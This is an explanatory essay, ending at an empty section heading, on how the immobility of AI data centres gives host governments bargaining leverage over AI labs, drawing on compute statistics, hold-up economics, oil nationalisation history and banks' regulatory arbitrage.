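# Physical immobility of AI data centres and government leverage over AI labs

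## What does an AI lab depend on that cannot be moved?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They train and run these models in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. The largest draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. A lab can send a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, across a border as a file in minutes or hours. It cannot move a data centre that way, and building a new one and connecting it to the grid usually takes years. A government with little hope of stopping the file may therefore still control the land, power and permits needed to use it at scale.

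That control may amount to leverage, meaning the ability to win a concession by threatening harm the other side cannot easily avoid. The amount of leverage depends on which parts of a lab's operation cannot be moved and which countries they are in.

Labs need computing power for training, which builds a model by running huge volumes of data through chips, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Many copies of a model can serve requests from many places at once, but training is less flexible. Developers usually concentrate the chips for training in one large data centre, because communication between distant chips reduces efficiency (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

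### Owners and tenants

Much of this machinery belongs to cloud providers, which operate data centres and rent out their computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing through filings, permits and satellite images, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own what they use. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, mostly runs on its own two Colossus sites in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of the first site to Anthropic, a competitor.

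Anthropic relies heavily on renting. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first six months of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed some $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), which cites the company's share prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. The prospectus also describes Anthropic Direct, a new programme through which the company hopes to depend less on cloud providers that are also its rivals. This programme also consists of leases. Outside partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

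A lab that rents a data centre can be almost as tied to it as one that owns it, depending on the lease. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX runs through May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors blog that pieced together the lab's commitments from its suppliers' filings. It also lists a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. A government that shut the SpaceX site would disrupt Anthropic's work for some months, while shutting the Kentucky campus could leave the lab with two decades of rent or a dispute over who bears the loss.

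### How fast each asset can cross a border

| Asset | Time to move abroad | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Minutes to hours | Security and law |
| Legal domicile | Probably months | Shareholder approval, tax, existing contracts |
| Staff | Probably months | Visas, and whether people will go |
| Rented workloads | About three months' notice on one large contract | Spare capacity in the new country |
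| Chips | Weeks to months, plus the wait for any licence | Export permission, lenders' claims, a powered building to receive them |
| Buildings, substations, grid connections, permits | Never; usually one to four years to replace | Power, equipment and local approval |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour.

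A lab can change its legal domicile through paperwork, though the process can be burdensome. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as the state of incorporation and San Francisco as the head office. Under the planned share structure, a company of the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so a vote to leave might be relatively easy to win. But the move would achieve little by itself, because the offices and data centres would still be in the United States, and so would most of the staff until they agreed to go and another country agreed to admit them.

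A lab that rents chips can move its workloads, the computing jobs themselves, without moving any machines. According to Forlini, Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns work to different chips across its cloud providers. The company built it to cut costs and avoid relying on one supplier, but it would also help in a dispute with a government. The software cannot make up for a shortage of chips, however, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that supply was tight and that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% that year. A lab that must leave one country needs a supplier in another with tens or hundreds of thousands of idle chips, and few suppliers have that many.

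AI chips are easy to move. CoreWeave, an AI cloud provider, needed about three months to start earning revenue from delivered hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by late 2025, according to figures Epoch AI took from the company's disclosures. Smuggling is better evidence that chips can be moved than any company's record. The United States forbids the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. This is an export control, a rule requiring government permission to send goods, software or technical access to foreign places or people. Yet by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

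Chips can be shipped abroad unless the law prevents it, whereas substations and grid connections are physically fixed. A government can lift an export control in a day if it gets what it wants, and determined people can evade one. Private contracts can also restrict where chips go. Anthropic's lease of more than a gigawatt of Google-designed chips is financed by $34.5 billion of debt, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the racks serve as the lenders' collateral. Lenders would presumably want a say before their collateral moved to another jurisdiction.

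The argument about leverage rests on the last row of the table. Power equipment and steel frames can be shipped, but most of a site's value lies in things that exist only there, so an empty field of the same size elsewhere could not replace it. Epoch AI lists these things as a large power connection, finished interconnection work (the studies, works and agreement needed to connect a big electricity user to the grid), permits, equipment and a construction pipeline already under way.

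Satellite images make it fairly easy to measure how long a replacement data centre takes to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of one to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, enough for around a million American homes. Some of those dates were still forecasts, including the shortest, xAI's own projection of twelve months for Colossus 2. Smaller sites can be built faster. The first Colossus, at around 300 megawatts, took 122 days, which Epoch AI called astonishing. By comparison, it expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to take four to five years.

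These figures probably understate how long a new site takes. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, which mostly leaves out the site search, permit applications and early grid studies. Its sample also covers only American sites that broke ground. In crowded European markets, the wait for electricity can be much longer than construction. Archdesk, a construction-software vendor citing the property firm JLL, puts the wait for a new site of just 50 megawatts at about eight years in London and ten in Amsterdam. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they are third-hand, but a lab that left Texas over a dispute would not get a grid connection in London quickly.

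### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its database of sites, puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the electricity the computers draw, excluding cooling and other overheads). Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of this, and the facility, land and utility works account for the other $12 billion. About two thirds of the money therefore buys equipment that could in principle be moved, while a third goes to land and what is fixed to it. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* summarises a similar breakdown by the research firm Bernstein, in which mechanical and electrical systems take close to a third of total spending.

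The immovable part makes up an even smaller share of yearly costs than of upfront costs, because chips go out of date in a few years while buildings last much longer. Epoch AI accounts for this with a capital recovery factor, the fraction of an asset's price that its owner must earn back each year to cover depreciation and financing. The factor is 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for facilities. Applying these to the figures above gives about $6.2 billion a year for the chips and $1.6 billion for everything fixed. Electricity costs around $0.6 billion a year under the same model's assumptions about price and use.

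A reader might conclude that the fixed works are a minor item which a rich lab could write off. On cost alone that is nearly right. The trouble is time. Chips that lose their building earn nothing until another one is ready, and at $6.2 billion a year a two-year wait burns through roughly half of what they cost. Lost sales come on top. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue while spending $5.6 billion on computing, by Forlini's account of the prospectus, or about two dollars for each dollar of computing. The ratio is an average and some of that computing went to research, so it would be wrong to assume that every lost dollar of computing costs exactly two of revenue. It does indicate where the pain would come from. A government that can take a powered site away, or hold up a new one, threatens the lab with delay far more than with the loss of a building.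 (Money already sunk into a site changes the bargaining in its own way, since the investor cannot take it along.)

### Which countries hold the computing

The United States holds most of the world's AI computing capacity. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An older Epoch AI count, from May 2025, measured the performance of known clusters of AI chips and put the US share at about three quarters and China's at 15%. The methods differ too much to infer a trend, but the estimates agree on the order of magnitude. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, uses a figure of around 5% for Europe's share in 2031.

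Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The share located in the United States is similar, but it is a separate measure, because some of these companies' computing is abroad and some of the computing in the United States has other owners.

If the October figures are right, about 18% of the world's AI computing is outside the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic together used roughly 15 to 20% of the world's working total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The dates and definitions do not match exactly, but the comparison suggests that to leave the United States without going to China, the two labs would need nearly all the AI chips in the rest of the world, which already have users.

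New construction could change this, but only as far as national grids allow. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity, 2.5% of China's, 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Any of these countries could host a few very large sites, and one of the bigger grids might support a single lab, but only China could host the whole American industry.

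### Exit and jurisdiction

A lab can exit a jurisdiction by ending sales there, moving its legal home, or moving its operations. Each escapes a different kind of authority. Territorial jurisdiction is a state's authority over what is located or happens on its land. Nationality jurisdiction is its authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. An American company's data centre in Malaysia is subject to both. Malaysia, where the building stands, is the host state, and the United States, where the company has its legal base, is the home state.

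A lab that stops selling in a country escapes that country's product rules but loses the revenue. A lab that moves its legal home weakens the old home state's claim to nationality jurisdiction, but its data centres remain under the same territorial authority. The lab can escape that authority only by moving its operations, which is slow and expensive. Anthropic is a Delaware company with much of its computing on an Amazon campus in Indiana, so taking only one of these steps would leave the United States with considerable power over it.

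A small country that hosts a large data centre serving a foreign lab can, acting alone, deny the lab use of the building. It can do this even if it has no say over the company's shares, directors or research staff, and even if the lab has few customers there worth keeping. The strength of this threat depends on how much of the lab's work runs in the building and how soon the lab could move that work elsewhere.

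### Where the argument comes from

The idea that governments can influence AI through its hardware owes much to Sastry and colleagues. They observe that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control, whereas computing hardware is tangible. They describe hardware as detectable, because large-scale training and deployment often need thousands of chips in a power-hungry data centre. It is also excludable, because whoever physically controls the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure what they do. The fourth property they list is that a small number of firms dominate several key steps in making the chips.

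Large AI data centres can still be detected from outside. Epoch AI finds them in commercial satellite images by looking for rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation, then reads the air-quality permits that the generators require. In December 2026 it estimated that it covered 46% of the world's working AI computing, with a wide range of 30 to 79%. A government with inspectors could surely do better than an outside research group. But outsiders often cannot tell who is using a site, because rental deals tend to be secret. A host government that wanted to pressure a particular lab would first have to make the landlord name its tenants.

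Sastry and colleagues were writing about how to regulate AI by seeing who is building what, steering computing towards beneficial uses, and enforcing rules against reckless ones. They did not set out to show that a data centre's host country gains bargaining power over the lab using it, and their four properties do not all favour the host. Concentrated chip production strengthens the states that can cut off supply, chiefly the United States and its allies, which can use that power against the host as well as the lab. Excludability does help the host, because its police and grid operator can reach the building.

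*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) considers how the location of AI hardware affects governments' power over AI. Some governments have authority over the developers themselves, as the United States does, and others over markets that developers depend on, as the European Union does. Most have neither. The paper suggests that these governments could still enforce rules on AI by governing the computing on their own soil, since a state can apply its laws to machines within its borders much more easily than to machines abroad, where other states may contest them.

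To find out which countries could do this, they examined the 187 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023. The results were discouraging for the countries with the most to gain. Only 39 countries had a cloud region, and only 30 had one offering the graphics chips that AI uses. China and the United States together had 49 of the 101 regions with such chips. The newest type, the H100, was available in eight American regions and one Dutch region. They called countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with older chips, more useful for inference, the "Compute South", and those with no public AI computing "Compute Deserts".

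The census counted regions but not the chips in each one, and it left out Google's own chips and all private clusters, which include some of the largest training sites. It is also three years old, which matters more because the location of AI chips has started to change. Malaysia appeared in the census with a single region of 2017-vintage chips. By late 2026, a site at Johor Bahru run by the operator DayOne was the fifth largest AI data centre in the world among those that Epoch AI tracks, with 473 megawatts of IT power. A country can evidently move out of the Compute South in a few years, but it gains power over a lab only if the lab comes to rely on the site. The four larger sites are all in the United States, which already had authority over the labs by other means.

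## How does a government's bargaining power change once a data centre is built?

A lab can seek offers from several governments before it chooses a site, but once it has put billions of dollars into one country, that country's government can demand more from it. The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift, known as the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). As Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) summarise it, the first deal between a multinational company and a host country favours the company. Power then shifts to the host as the company's assets become hostages, and the host imposes new conditions, from higher taxes to complete expropriation.

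Vernon was interested in a wider mismatch between multinationals and states. Eden (2000) explains that a multinational works across the world while a state's authority ends at its border, yet the company depends on the state for its legitimacy there. A data centre reduces the company's advantage by tying part of it to one place.

### Why a fixed investment invites new demands

Private firms face the same problem with each other, which economists call hold-up. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate it with a printing press. A printer installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and its purchase price works out at $4,000 a day, so the printer just breaks even. Another publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500 a day for the same service. Once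 the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the price almost to $3,500, because the printer would do no better by refusing.

Klein and colleagues call the $2,000 at risk the appropriable quasi-rent, meaning the amount by which the asset is worth more with its present user than with the next-best one. If there were no other publisher nearby, the printer could only move the press, which would then bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day after running costs, and the amount at risk would rise to $3,000. The publisher doesn't need a monopoly in the ordinary sense to take this amount, because many publishers might have wanted the press before the printer installed it.

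A host government resembles the publisher, except that it supplies land, power and permission instead of revenue. *Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) describes how competition among many possible partners gives way to a "bilateral monopoly", in which each side has only the other to deal with. One of its examples is a plant built next to the customer it supplies, which would be prohibitively expensive to move. A long-term contract helps, but the two sides cannot foresee everything, and each has reason to haggle over whatever the contract left out.

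However, both sides can be locked in. A utility that builds a power station for one campus needs that customer to stay, and a town may come to depend on the campus for its budget. Klein and colleagues similarly note that a printer could threaten to remove its press, leaving a newspaper unable to publish. They suggest this is why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. Books are less urgent, so publishers can use a press anywhere in the country. By the same reasoning, a host has less leverage over routine inference that a lab could run at a dozen sites than over a training run that needs a single very large site.

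### The threat to leave

A company unhappy with its host government can complain or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit, and argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that a complaint carries more weight when whoever makes it could credibly leave. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) traces how eighteenth-century writers applied a similar idea to property. Montesquieu believed that the bill of exchange, which let merchants send wealth abroad without a trace, had forced rulers to govern more wisely. Adam Smith observed that a landowner is tied to the country where the land is, while the owner of capital is "a citizen of the world" who can move it elsewhere to escape a burdensome tax.

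An AI lab has both movable and immovable property. Its model weights are even easier to move than a bill of exchange, but they earn little without data centres, which are almost as hard to move as land.

Hirschman argues that capital flight is a less effective threat in the largest countries, because owners there feel they have nowhere else to go, so they try to influence public opinion and policy instead. This fits the United States well, since a large lab that left would struggle to find enough chips elsewhere. A lab in a dispute with Washington will probably get further by lobbying than by threatening to move.

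Governments can respond to exit by giving people reasons to stay or by preventing them from leaving. When emigration alarmed Ireland in the 1950s, it adopted an economic plan meant to encourage people to stay. East Germany built the Berlin Wall to stop its people leaving. A government afraid of losing its data centres could likewise offer the owners better terms or forbid them to take their chips out of the country.

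### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the split between buildings and chips is close to that of a real campus. A lab plans to spend $12 billion on fixed works and $28 billion on chips. The campus will earn a profit of $10 billion a year and would take three years to replace. The next-best site, in another country, is just as good but costs $1 billion more.

Before construction, the government can extract at most that $1 billion. If it asks for more, the lab will build in the other country.

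After construction, a lab that has to leave loses the $12 billion of fixed works and, while it rebuilds, three years of profit worth $30 billion. Leaving now costs $42 billion. If the law forbids the lab to export its chips, it loses those as well and the cost rises to $70 billion. If it can find spare capacity elsewhere within a year, it loses only one year of profit, and the cost of leaving with its chips falls from $42 billion to $22 billion. (These sums ignore interest, any resale of trapped chips, and the extra $1 billion for the other site.)

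The lab would pay at most $42 billion to avoid moving, and the government may get far less. The lab would pay less if selling the chips and closing the business were cheaper than moving. The $42 billion figure also applies only if the government acts without warning. With three years' notice, the lab could build a replacement while the old campus kept running, and leaving would cost it only the $12 billion of fixed works. An order to switch off the power next week is therefore a much stronger threat than a tax rise that the lab can foresee.

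The government would also lose if it carried out its threat. Suppose the campus is worth $10 billion to it in taxes and other benefits. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction in economics, two sides with equal bargaining power evenly split the gain from reaching a deal. If the lab would lose $42 billion, it would pay the government half the difference between their losses, or $16 billion.

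| Situation | Lab's loss if talks fail | Government's loss | Predicted payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet built, equal site available at once | $1bn | $10bn | Government pays $4.5bn |
| Not yet built, other site ready a year later | $11bn | $10bn | Lab pays $0.5bn |
| Built, three years to replace | $42bn | $10bn | Lab pays $16bn |
| Built, chips cannot leave | $70bn | $10bn | Lab pays $30bn |
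| Built, spare capacity within a year | $22bn | $10bn | Lab pays $6bn |
| Built, lab has three years' notice | $12bn | $10bn | Lab pays $1bn |

The even split is only an assumption, and a government facing an election or a lab racing a competitor might accept a much worse deal. But the arithmetic shows why a government might begin by paying a lab and end by charging it. Before construction, the government has more to lose than the lab. If the rival country also valued the campus at $10 billion and would offer all of it, the first government would have to offer $9 billion to win.

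If good sites are scarce, a government with land and spare electricity could have real leverage before construction starts. Losing a site would mean delay, and in the table's example a year's delay costs the lab ten times as much as the difference in construction costs. This is a weakness in the usual account, in which the host gains power only after the investor builds.

### What happened in oil

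The history of oil seems to support Vernon's argument, but it is not an independent test, because his argument began with natural resources. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's AI companies with the American and British firms that produced oil in the Middle East during the twentieth century. The paper is mainly about how companies sell "sovereign" AI to governments and is not meant to test a theory of bargaining, but its history of these oil firms is still useful here.

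Foreign oil companies signed concessions, agreements that gave them exclusive rights over land. In Iran, disputes over production, labour and profits broke out repeatedly in the first half of the twentieth century. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, responded with formulas for calculating royalties, which let it compromise over money while keeping its control of the oil out of the discussion.

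The host countries eventually won much more than royalties. A 1962 United Nations resolution declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, a principle that became central to legal arguments over nationalisation. In the 1970s new kinds of contract replaced the concessions, and the producing countries gained rights over their oil and coordinated how much they pumped. The pressure on investors continued after that, and in 2007 Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects, costing the company $4.5 billion.

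Yew and colleagues report that Middle Eastern oil producers still depended on foreign expertise after nationalisation, because local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines while engineering and research stayed abroad. British companies' training programmes were meant to make workers more productive, not to prepare them to run an oil company. Governments that could not scrutinise a company's operations had little real authority over it, even under contracts that favoured them on paper.

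A government that seized a data centre would have an even harder time. Unlike oil in the ground, AI chips go out of date within a few years. The lab could probably delete its model weights before the police reached the servers, and its engineers could refuse to stay. The government would also need software. Yew and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's NeMo, a set of tools for building models, which requires a licence for commercial use starting at $4,500 per chip per year. The government might rent out the machines for a while, but it would soon need new ones, and the countries that control their supply might not sell to it.

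A host's willingness to carry out a threat to expel a company depends partly on what it would keep afterwards. An oil state that expelled a company kept the field and could sell the oil, so the expulsion might even leave it richer. A state that expels an AI lab loses the lab's taxes and is left with an ageing building. It can still do the lab enormous harm by switching off the power, but it would gain almost nothing from doing so.

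Ageing chips also give the lab another chance to bargain every few years. An oil company's big costs came early, whereas a lab must keep spending to stay competitive. In the worked example, the lab will soon have to decide where to put another $28 billion of chips. The old campus has an advantage because its fixed works are already there, but the lab can plan a move in advance and avoid the three-year gap. A government that wants to host the next generation of chips therefore has reason to treat the lab well now.

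Yew and colleagues also point out that oil companies came to buy something they lacked and the host had, whereas AI companies present themselves as sellers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "every country needs sovereign AI." A government that believes this will negotiate more like an anxious customer than like the owner of an oil field.

### How labs keep their bargaining power

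Vernon's model and the worked example predict that governments will compete for data centres before construction, and many do. At least 37 American states offer incentives to attract them, according to *The AI Arms Race Comes to Your Backyard* (2026), an article in Area Development, a trade magazine for companies choosing sites.

However, a lab that wins large subsidies at the start may strengthen the government's bargaining position later. A government that has promised away most of a campus's taxes for twenty years has less revenue to lose by shutting the campus down. In the example, a government that gave up $9 billion of its $10 billion benefit in yearly tax breaks would lose only $1 billion from a closure, and the predicted payment from the lab would rise from $16 billion to $20.5 billion.

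A lab's best protection may be the prospect of its next project. Klein and colleagues argue that firms often keep their promises because a cheated partner will take future business elsewhere, which matters a great deal because going to court is expensive. A lab can apply the same discipline to a government by building a campus in stages or hinting at a second one, and other companies would also notice how the government treated the lab. If mistreating the lab would cost the government $32 billion in future investment on top of the $10 billion, the government's total loss would equal the lab's $42 billion, and the predicted payment would fall to zero.

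This argument is strong where a government badly wants more data centres. It fails where the government has no spare electricity for another campus, or where voters do not want one and so lose nothing by refusing it. Area Development reports that project cancellations caused by local opposition rose from two in 2023 to 25 in 2025, with 21 of the 25 in the second half of the year. Illinois has paused its data centre tax incentives for two years, and twelve other states, including Virginia and Georgia, are considering similar measures.

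It is harder to tell whether places that ask more of companies lose investment to places that ask less. The cancellations show that communities can stop a project, but Area Development does not trace how many of the cancelled projects went ahead elsewhere. One case suggests that a company may prefer to improve its offer rather than go elsewhere. After local opposition stopped a proposed data centre in Wisconsin, Microsoft launched a national programme of commitments to communities. It has also announced a second project in the state, similar to the one it already had there.

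Companies can also try to limit a government's later choices before they invest. A stabilisation clause in an investment contract is the host's promise not to apply later changes in tax or regulation to the project, or to compensate the investor if it does. A bilateral investment treaty gives similar protection to investors from a partner country, and often lets them take disputes to international arbitration instead of the host's courts. The legal scholar Guzmán argues that developing countries sign these treaties because a binding promise gives each an edge over the others in attracting investment, even though the resulting competition may leave them worse off as a group.

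These promises have some force. In the 1970s, arbitrators hearing claims over nationalised oil concessions in Libya and Kuwait rejected the idea that a state could freely break its contracts with foreign investors. But governments have renegotiated concessions often enough that Dickstein (1988), in *Revitalizing the International Law Governing Concession Agreements*, doubts how far such agreements bind them in practice. A company with more to lose than the host government may agree to new terms without bringing a case.

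Klein and colleagues warn that even a clearly enforceable contract can leave a firm open to hold-up, because the other party can use the threat of lost production during a lawsuit to bargain. Delay makes hold-up especially likely for a lab. An award several years later might cover the lab's lost profits, but by then its competitors could have trained several generations of models. The claim might also belong to the company that owns the building and not to the lab that rents it.

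Investment treaties protect foreign investors, so they do not help with most of the largest AI campuses, which are in the United States and serve American companies. Those companies have contracts and the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. This requirement makes outright seizure expensive, but it offers much less protection against a new tax or a delay in getting electricity.

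## Why could banks and software firms move more easily?

Banks have often escaped a rule by changing which of their companies signs a contract. The traders, customers and money can stay where they were. This is regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity, or its legal form, where the rules are lighter while still serving the same customers.

The legal scholar Victor Fleischer set out a general theory of regulatory arbitrage in 2010. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) quotes his central claim that companies exploit a gap between the "economic substance" of a deal and its regulatory treatment. In Fleischer's example, a company would be best governed as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. The business is the same either way, and the move makes sense as long as the tax saving exceeds the extra cost.

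A data centre gives a lab much less room for regulatory arbitrage. A limit on electricity applies to the electricity itself, and a lab can't connect an Indiana campus to another state's grid by changing its contracts or shareholders. It can still use arbitrage to avoid rules that depend on legal form, such as those on tax or corporate governance.

Other things hold companies back too. Pollman's summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), lists the constraints Fleischer identified as legal, professional, ethical and political, plus the cost of arranging the deal. It adds that laws come in bundles. A company that wants California's engineers and investors also has to accept its high taxes, and an AI lab that needs a site's working substation has to accept the laws that apply there.

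### Dollars that stayed in New York

*The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Murray, 2026) traces the phrase "regulatory arbitrage" to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation. One of the earliest large cases was the Eurodollar market, which developed in London from the late 1950s. A Eurodollar is a dollar deposit at a bank outside the United States. American rules capped the interest that banks could pay on many deposits and made them hold reserves, while Britain mostly did not regulate foreigners' dollar deposits. A bank in London could therefore offer depositors a better rate.

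A company with $10 million in a New York bank can deposit it in London by telling its bank to pay a London bank, which keeps an account at a second New York bank. The first New York bank pays the second, which credits the London bank's account. The London bank then records that it owes the company $10 million. The company now earns the London interest rate, and the London bank has dollars to lend. The dollars have only moved from one New York bank to another, but the debt to the depositor is now owed in London, under a different set of rules.

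American regulators could still regulate some of the business that moved abroad. In 1969 the Federal Reserve imposed reserve requirements on money that American banks borrowed from their own foreign branches. In the 1980s the United States phased out most of the interest caps, which removed one of the original reasons to go to London.

The market's dependence on New York also gave the United States power over foreign banks. Banks still settle most large dollar payments to each other through accounts in the United States, which is called dollar clearing. In 2014 France's largest bank, BNP Paribas, had to pay $8.9 billion over evidence that it had moved billions of dollars through the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and other clients, as OCCRP reports in *Global Banks Defy U.S. Crackdowns By Serving Oligarchs, Criminals, and Terrorists*. New York's banking regulator also suspended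 some of the bank's dollar clearing for a year.

The fine may have been a lesser threat than a long ban from dollar clearing, which would be much harder for an international bank to absorb. In the same article John Cassara, a former special agent assigned to the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, says that such penalties are a tiny fraction of big banks' profits, and that shareholders pay them instead of the bankers responsible. So a government had leverage even in finance, where a deposit can change countries in an afternoon, because one part of the system did not move.

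### Swaps that moved on paper

A swap is a contract to exchange future payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. Companies use swaps to protect themselves against changing prices, and others use them to speculate. After swaps helped bring down large financial firms in 2008, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which regulated swaps heavily. The act required many standard swaps to go through a clearing house, which collects collateral from both sides, and to trade on platforms open to competitors.

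The banks had a lot to lose. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015) puts the value of swap dealing at $40 billion to $60 billion a year for the 16 large banks that dominated it. Compliance was also expensive. *Designing Regulation for Mobile Financial Markets* (Beylin, 2020) cites an estimate of about $5 billion for the cost of new technology alone for the 15 largest dealers.

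The banks' ability to avoid American swaps rules depended on how the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main swaps regulator, defined an American bank. Under its July 2013 guidance, a foreign branch counted as part of the bank, so most of the rules still applied to it, although it could satisfy some of them by following equivalent foreign law. A foreign subsidiary did not count, even if the bank owned all of it, provided its legal base and main place of business were abroad. A bank could therefore sell the same swap from the same London building under very different rules, depending on whether it used a branch or a subsidiary.

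But many of the American rules still applied if the parent company guaranteed the subsidiary's swaps, and at the time nearly all swaps carried such a guarantee. The banks' lobbyists fought for a narrow definition of "guarantee", and the banks read a footnote in the final guidance to mean that only explicit promises counted. They then asked their clients to sign new contracts without the guarantee.

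Goldman Sachs prepared early, asking clients in March 2012 for standing permission to move their swaps between its companies around the world whenever it chose. A client could agree a swap with Goldman in New York in the morning and be dealing with the London company by the afternoon. One derivatives lawyer estimated that the five biggest American banks had changed hundreds of thousands of contracts by mid-2014. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the changes or find another bank.

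American banks' recorded monthly trading in euro interest rate swaps between dealers, one of the largest swap markets, fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion by August 2014. Levinson reports that the banks were trading as much as ever, but their trades appeared in the data as those of European banks.

Beylin tested whether this was a real move. Trading between dealers in the United States fell by nearly half after late 2013, while American customers bought at least as many swaps as before and American banks' worldwide dealing stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that the banks moved their trading with other dealers abroad and kept serving customers at home.

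Customers mostly stayed because moving would have cost them more than it was worth, and some of the rules were meant to protect them. Since the rules apply when either side of the deal is American, a bank could not escape them by moving without its customers. Similarly, an AI lab that moved its data centres abroad but kept selling to Americans would still face any American rules that apply to sales.

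ISDA, the swaps industry's trade association, denied in *A decent weekend. Not much going on…* (2014) that anything had escaped regulation. It said that regulators in the other country still oversaw these trades, and that the major jurisdictions differed little on clearing, reporting and collateral. Bank executives also told Levinson that European exchanges had refused to deal with them for fear of coming under American rules. These are fair points, but Britain had no equivalent at the time to the rule requiring trades on open platforms, and Beylin identifies that rule as one that dealers escaped by moving.

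It is also unclear how much risk left the United States. A client who gives up a parent company's guarantee should want a better price in return, yet investors told Levinson that prices hardly changed. One explanation is that clients expected the parent to pay in a crisis anyway. If they were right, the parent banks in New York still carried the risk on contracts that had moved to London.

### How far regulators were willing to follow

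The United States had several ways to respond. The Dodd-Frank Act allows regulators to bar companies based in a foreign country from the American swaps market if that country's lax rules threaten American financial stability. In 2015 the CFTC also proposed applying its collateral rules to a "Foreign Consolidated Subsidiary" whether or not the parent guaranteed the subsidiary's swaps, according to *CFTC Proposes Rule on Margin Requirements for Uncleared Swaps in Cross-Border Transactions* in the National Law Review. The CFTC adopted a final version in 2016.

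Beylin's alternative is to let the subsidiary trade as it likes but stop its losses from reaching the American parent. Several agencies would have to cooperate and refuse to rescue the subsidiary in a crisis, when the temptation to do so would be greatest.

In 2020 the CFTC chose to regulate cross-border swaps less broadly. In the *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Cross-Border Swap Rule* (2020), Tarbert argued that the CFTC did not need to be "the world's policeman for all swaps" because nearly all the G20 countries now had similar rules. He said companies would face overlapping laws if every country regulated any trade with a remote link to it. Foreign finance ministries had been making similar complaints since 2012.

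One of Tarbert's fellow commissioners, Dan Berkovitz, voted against the rule. In the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule* (2020), he warned that American banks could now negotiate swaps with foreign clients from offices in the United States, book them in a foreign subsidiary, and pass the risk back to the parent. Some banks were already booking close to half of their swaps with other banks through foreign subsidiaries. The rule created a category for large, risky subsidiaries, but the CFTC estimated that "few, if any" companies would fall into it.

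Whichever of them was right, the United States never lost the ability to regulate these banks, because the parent companies and many of the customers were still American. The banks escaped regulation because regulators had defined location narrowly and later decided not to pursue them further, partly out of respect for other governments. An AI lab with an American parent would be in much the same position if it put its contracts in a foreign subsidiary, and it would also have data centres that it could not move.

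### Why software seemed impossible to govern

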